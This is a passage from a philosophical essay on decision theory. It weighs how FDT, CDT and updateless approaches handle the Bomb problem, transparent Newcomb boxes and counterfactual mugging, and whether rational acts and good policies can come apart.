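The first four rows have the same structure. In each case, the agent accepts a loss it can see for the sake of a gain in possibilities it has ruled out, and Guaranteed Payoffs forbids the choice for the same reason.

The last two rows are different. An agent that would leave the thousand usually sees a full box, and it gets the million because of its policy. An agent that would take Left sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes the agent in Bomb as being in an "impossible reality", whereas the agent at the full box only has to make a possible one real.

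Bomb is therefore closer to a different version of the glass boxes, in which the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing B empty, and the agent does see it empty. An agent following the best policy then leaves the thousand and gets nothing, because the predictor wrongly expected it to take the thousand. Someone who finds that absurd might still think it sensible to leave the thousand when B contains a million.

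### Can an agent leave the thousand and avoid the bomb?

A theory can use this contrast to treat the two cases differently. Suppose an agent follows the best policy only when doing so leaves it better off than it could have expected to be without that policy. This is Gauthier's test for keeping a plan, extended to policies that nobody adopted. At the full box, the agent again leaves the thousand. In Bomb, taking Left means death, and without the policy the agent would have lost only $100, so it takes Right. It also pays the driver in the city but refuses to pay the predictor in counterfactual mugging.

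This seems a principled place to draw the line, because the agent makes sacrifices only for policies that have benefited it. But the predictor foresees that such an agent will take Right, so the agent nearly always finds a bomb and pays $100. Like Gauthier's chooser, it loses out in the same way when the prediction is about what it would do on seeing B empty. Some defenders of FDT doubt that any theory could take Right in Bomb and do as well as FDT everywhere else, and this one doesn't. The agent also can't justify avoiding the bomb by Guaranteed Payoffs, because it violates that principle whenever it leaves the thousand.

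It has gruesome consequences of its own. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he expects that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. You wake up, and the thirty years pass. Bentham's Bulldog finds it crazy to cut off your leg to make waking up more likely when you are already awake.

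Cutting off the leg is still the better policy by the prior, provided that losing it is less than about 99.9% as bad as waking up was good. You have also already had the benefit, so you aren't excused under the restricted theory as the agent in Bomb is. The case has the same structure as the desert problem, but the loss is greater and there is nobody to pay, so it is a useful test for people who would pay the driver. If they wouldn't cut off the leg even when thirty years of life were plainly worth the loss, gratitude to the driver probably explains much of their willingness to pay.

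The simulation argument separates the cases in a different way. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in front of a bomb, and the agent cares about what happens to the real agent. If the agent expects to take Right, it expects to see a bomb once in the simulation and almost certainly once in reality, so it thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would then mean a 50% chance of burning to death to save $100, so CDT recommends Right. At the full box, CDT recommends leaving the thousand whatever the agent expects to do.

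But CDT also recommends Left to an agent that expects to take Left. That agent should think it is almost certainly the simulation, because its real box would almost never contain a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* relies on this when it denies that a follower of FDT takes Left knowing that it will burn. The argument is sound for an agent already disposed to take Left, but it gives an agent disposed to take Right no reason to change. As another reader pointed out, the argument also fails if the predictor studied the agent's brain without simulating it, although FDT still recommends Left in that case.

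### Is the burning agent just unlucky?

Demski defends taking Left without appealing to simulations. He holds that success should be measured by expected utility under the prior that defines the decision problem, and that Left does far better by this measure. He compares the objection to a gambler calling a bet irrational because he lost it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Vaniver compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

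Both comparisons leave out what makes Bomb difficult, which is that the agent knows the outcome and can still take Right. The gambler and the passengers had to choose before they knew the outcome, and they have nothing left to decide. An agent who takes Left is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards anyway. Vaniver's bet on a coin is a better comparison, because someone who has lost can still refuse to pay, and many people find it reasonable that they should pay. But a person who pays a dollar after losing may do so out of a sense of fair play, which has no clear counterpart in Bomb.

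MacAskill has a separate objection to judging by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that if you judge by your prior, you should still take the avocado. Demski answers that the prior ranks policies, and choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to like does better than always choosing avocado. Demski's answer is right, because your policy doesn't affect which sandwich you turn out to like.

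Demski also suggests that FDT could satisfy a restricted form of Guaranteed Payoffs, one that applies only to agents whose priors made them certain of everything. It wouldn't apply to Bomb, because the predictor sometimes errs and so the agent's prior left it uncertain what Left would contain. He adds that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the cases in which Left is empty, and he thinks agents should be judged on how they handle every case it includes.

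The demand for a construction is reasonable when the question is how well a theory performs, because a test must specify which agents end up in which situations. The demand less clearly settles what an agent should do once it is in one. Demski grants that his approach in a sense changes the problem, which MacAskill posed for an agent that already knows about the bomb. His restricted principle also constrains very little, since hardly any agent was certain of its situation from the start. And it faces the difficulty of choosing a prior, because an agent whose prior already includes the bomb will take Right.

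### What if the predictor is never wrong?

If the predictor were infallible, an agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb would never see one, so nobody would burn by following FDT. Demski concludes that a critic must either allow for error, which brings back uncertainty in the prior, or ask the agent to consider an act that the description makes impossible.

That is a good reason not to base the objection on a perfect predictor. MacAskill's predictor can err, so a follower of FDT can see the bomb and burn, however rarely. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the rarity doesn't matter, because a theory should give sensible advice in every situation where it applies. Followers of FDT have objected that the agent doesn't burn "for no benefit", since being disposed to take Left has made it better off in expectation. He answers that when the agent acts, it knows the act will bring no benefit.

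His answer assumes that only what can still happen counts as a benefit. One LessWrong reader objected that this takes CDT for granted, and that the same reasoning would support two-boxing in the opaque problem. But a follower of EDT one-boxes in the opaque problem and would still refuse the bomb, so refusing it doesn't depend on CDT. Bentham's Bulldog does assume that the agent should disregard possibilities it has ruled out, which defenders of updateless theories deny. He has described the disagreement vividly but given them no argument they must accept.

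### Concern for oneself

Dai thinks one version of the objection works, at least against a theory meant for human beings. Suppose the simulation does see a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A strictly selfish person wouldn't care about the real agent if they were the simulation. The choice therefore matters to them only if they are real, and then taking Left will burn them, so they should take Right.

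An updateless agent can't reason this way, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, with no marker for which person is "me". It therefore has to care about its copies as much as about itself. Dai thinks people plausibly do have selfish values that need such a marker, and that the intuition in favour of Right may partly reflect them. He doesn't think an AI system should have such values, so he sees no problem in this respect with using updateless theory to work out how AI systems should decide.

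A reader replied that, before opening their eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said that it is rational for someone who hasn't done so to take Right, and that he didn't know how to answer this unless selfish values are somehow mistaken. Some of the LessWrong readers who answered Bentham's Bulldog think selfish values are mistaken. One argued that personal identity has no precise boundaries and that a simulation should want the person outside it to do well.

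Dai's explanation doesn't help anyone who wants to leave the thousand and avoid the bomb, because an agent that is selfish in this way takes both transparent boxes too. His explanation also covers only predictors that run simulations, and Bomb seems just as objectionable if the predictor worked from a brain scan.

### A truce between acts and policies

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill proposes a theory, Global CDT, that evaluates everything by its expected effects, including acts, characters, rules and ways of making decisions. The right act and the right character are each the one with the best expected effects, but a person with the right character can fail to do the right act. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be a cooperative person, since other people can often tell what sort of person you are. He compares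 this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win does better to follow rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces.

Wyeth draws a similar distinction in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An action theory is about choosing the best act, a policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment may read it, and an agent theory is about how best to physically build an agent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* would keep the name "decision theory" for the study of rational acts and treat FDT as part of a separate study of which commitments it would have been good to make. Its author suggests this to make FDT easier to accept, but prefers the more ambitious view.

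On these proposals, someone can consistently say that the rational act is to take both boxes and that it is better to be an agent who leaves the thousand. Bentham's Bulldog already takes this kind of view about blackmail. If a predictor blackmails only people who would give in, it is better to be disposed to refuse, but he thinks someone who is blackmailed anyway should pay $100 to avoid having their life ruined.

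However, Global CDT ranks characters by their effects, so it favours the one-boxing character only while that character can still influence the prediction. If the agent was born after the prediction, Global CDT recommends both the act of two-boxing and the character that leads to it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* raises a related problem for counterfactual mugging. If the laws of physics determined that the coin would land tails, heads was never possible. An agent that has learned the result then gives heads no weight, whether it is evaluating its act or its character.

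The truce also leaves open which evaluation an agent should act on. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that decision theory is about what is rational, and that nobody denies that one-boxers do better on average. A reader asked its author to stop using the word "rational" and name the real-world effects he was trying to achieve. That is a fair question about designing agents or raising children, but it is a weaker challenge to someone in front of the full box, because the real-world effect of two-boxing there is an extra thousand dollars.

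Demski rejects the truce because he thinks the evaluations ought to agree. The best decision procedure should follow the best policies, which should consist of the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this requirement because in many problems each recommends letting FDT make later decisions, while FDT recommends itself. Distinguishing between acts and procedures makes the failure easier to describe but doesn't remove it. He adds that MacAskill's own approach can accommodate FDT if it evaluates the output of an algorithm on a given input, since "Left" is then the output with the best expected effects in Bomb.

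The claim about what CDT would choose is too strong, because CDT would build a successor that still two-boxes when the prediction was made before the successor was built. The requirement itself has some merit. In MacAskill's chess example, the useful rules of thumb differ from the standard of winning because players can't calculate every move. A player who could would not need the rules. With the transparent boxes, the best act differs from the best policy even for an agent that calculates perfectly, so limits on calculation can't explain the difference.

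A two-boxer can explain the gap in another way. The predictor responds to the agent's disposition before the agent acts, so there is no reason to expect the disposition that leads the predictor to put in the million to also produce the act that collects the most money. Anyone who accepts Demski's requirement must also accept its implication in Bomb, where the best policy includes taking Left even when it contains a bomb. If someone is more confident that taking Left is wrong in that case than that acts and policies must agree, they have a reason to give up the requirement, and with it this argument for leaving the thousand.
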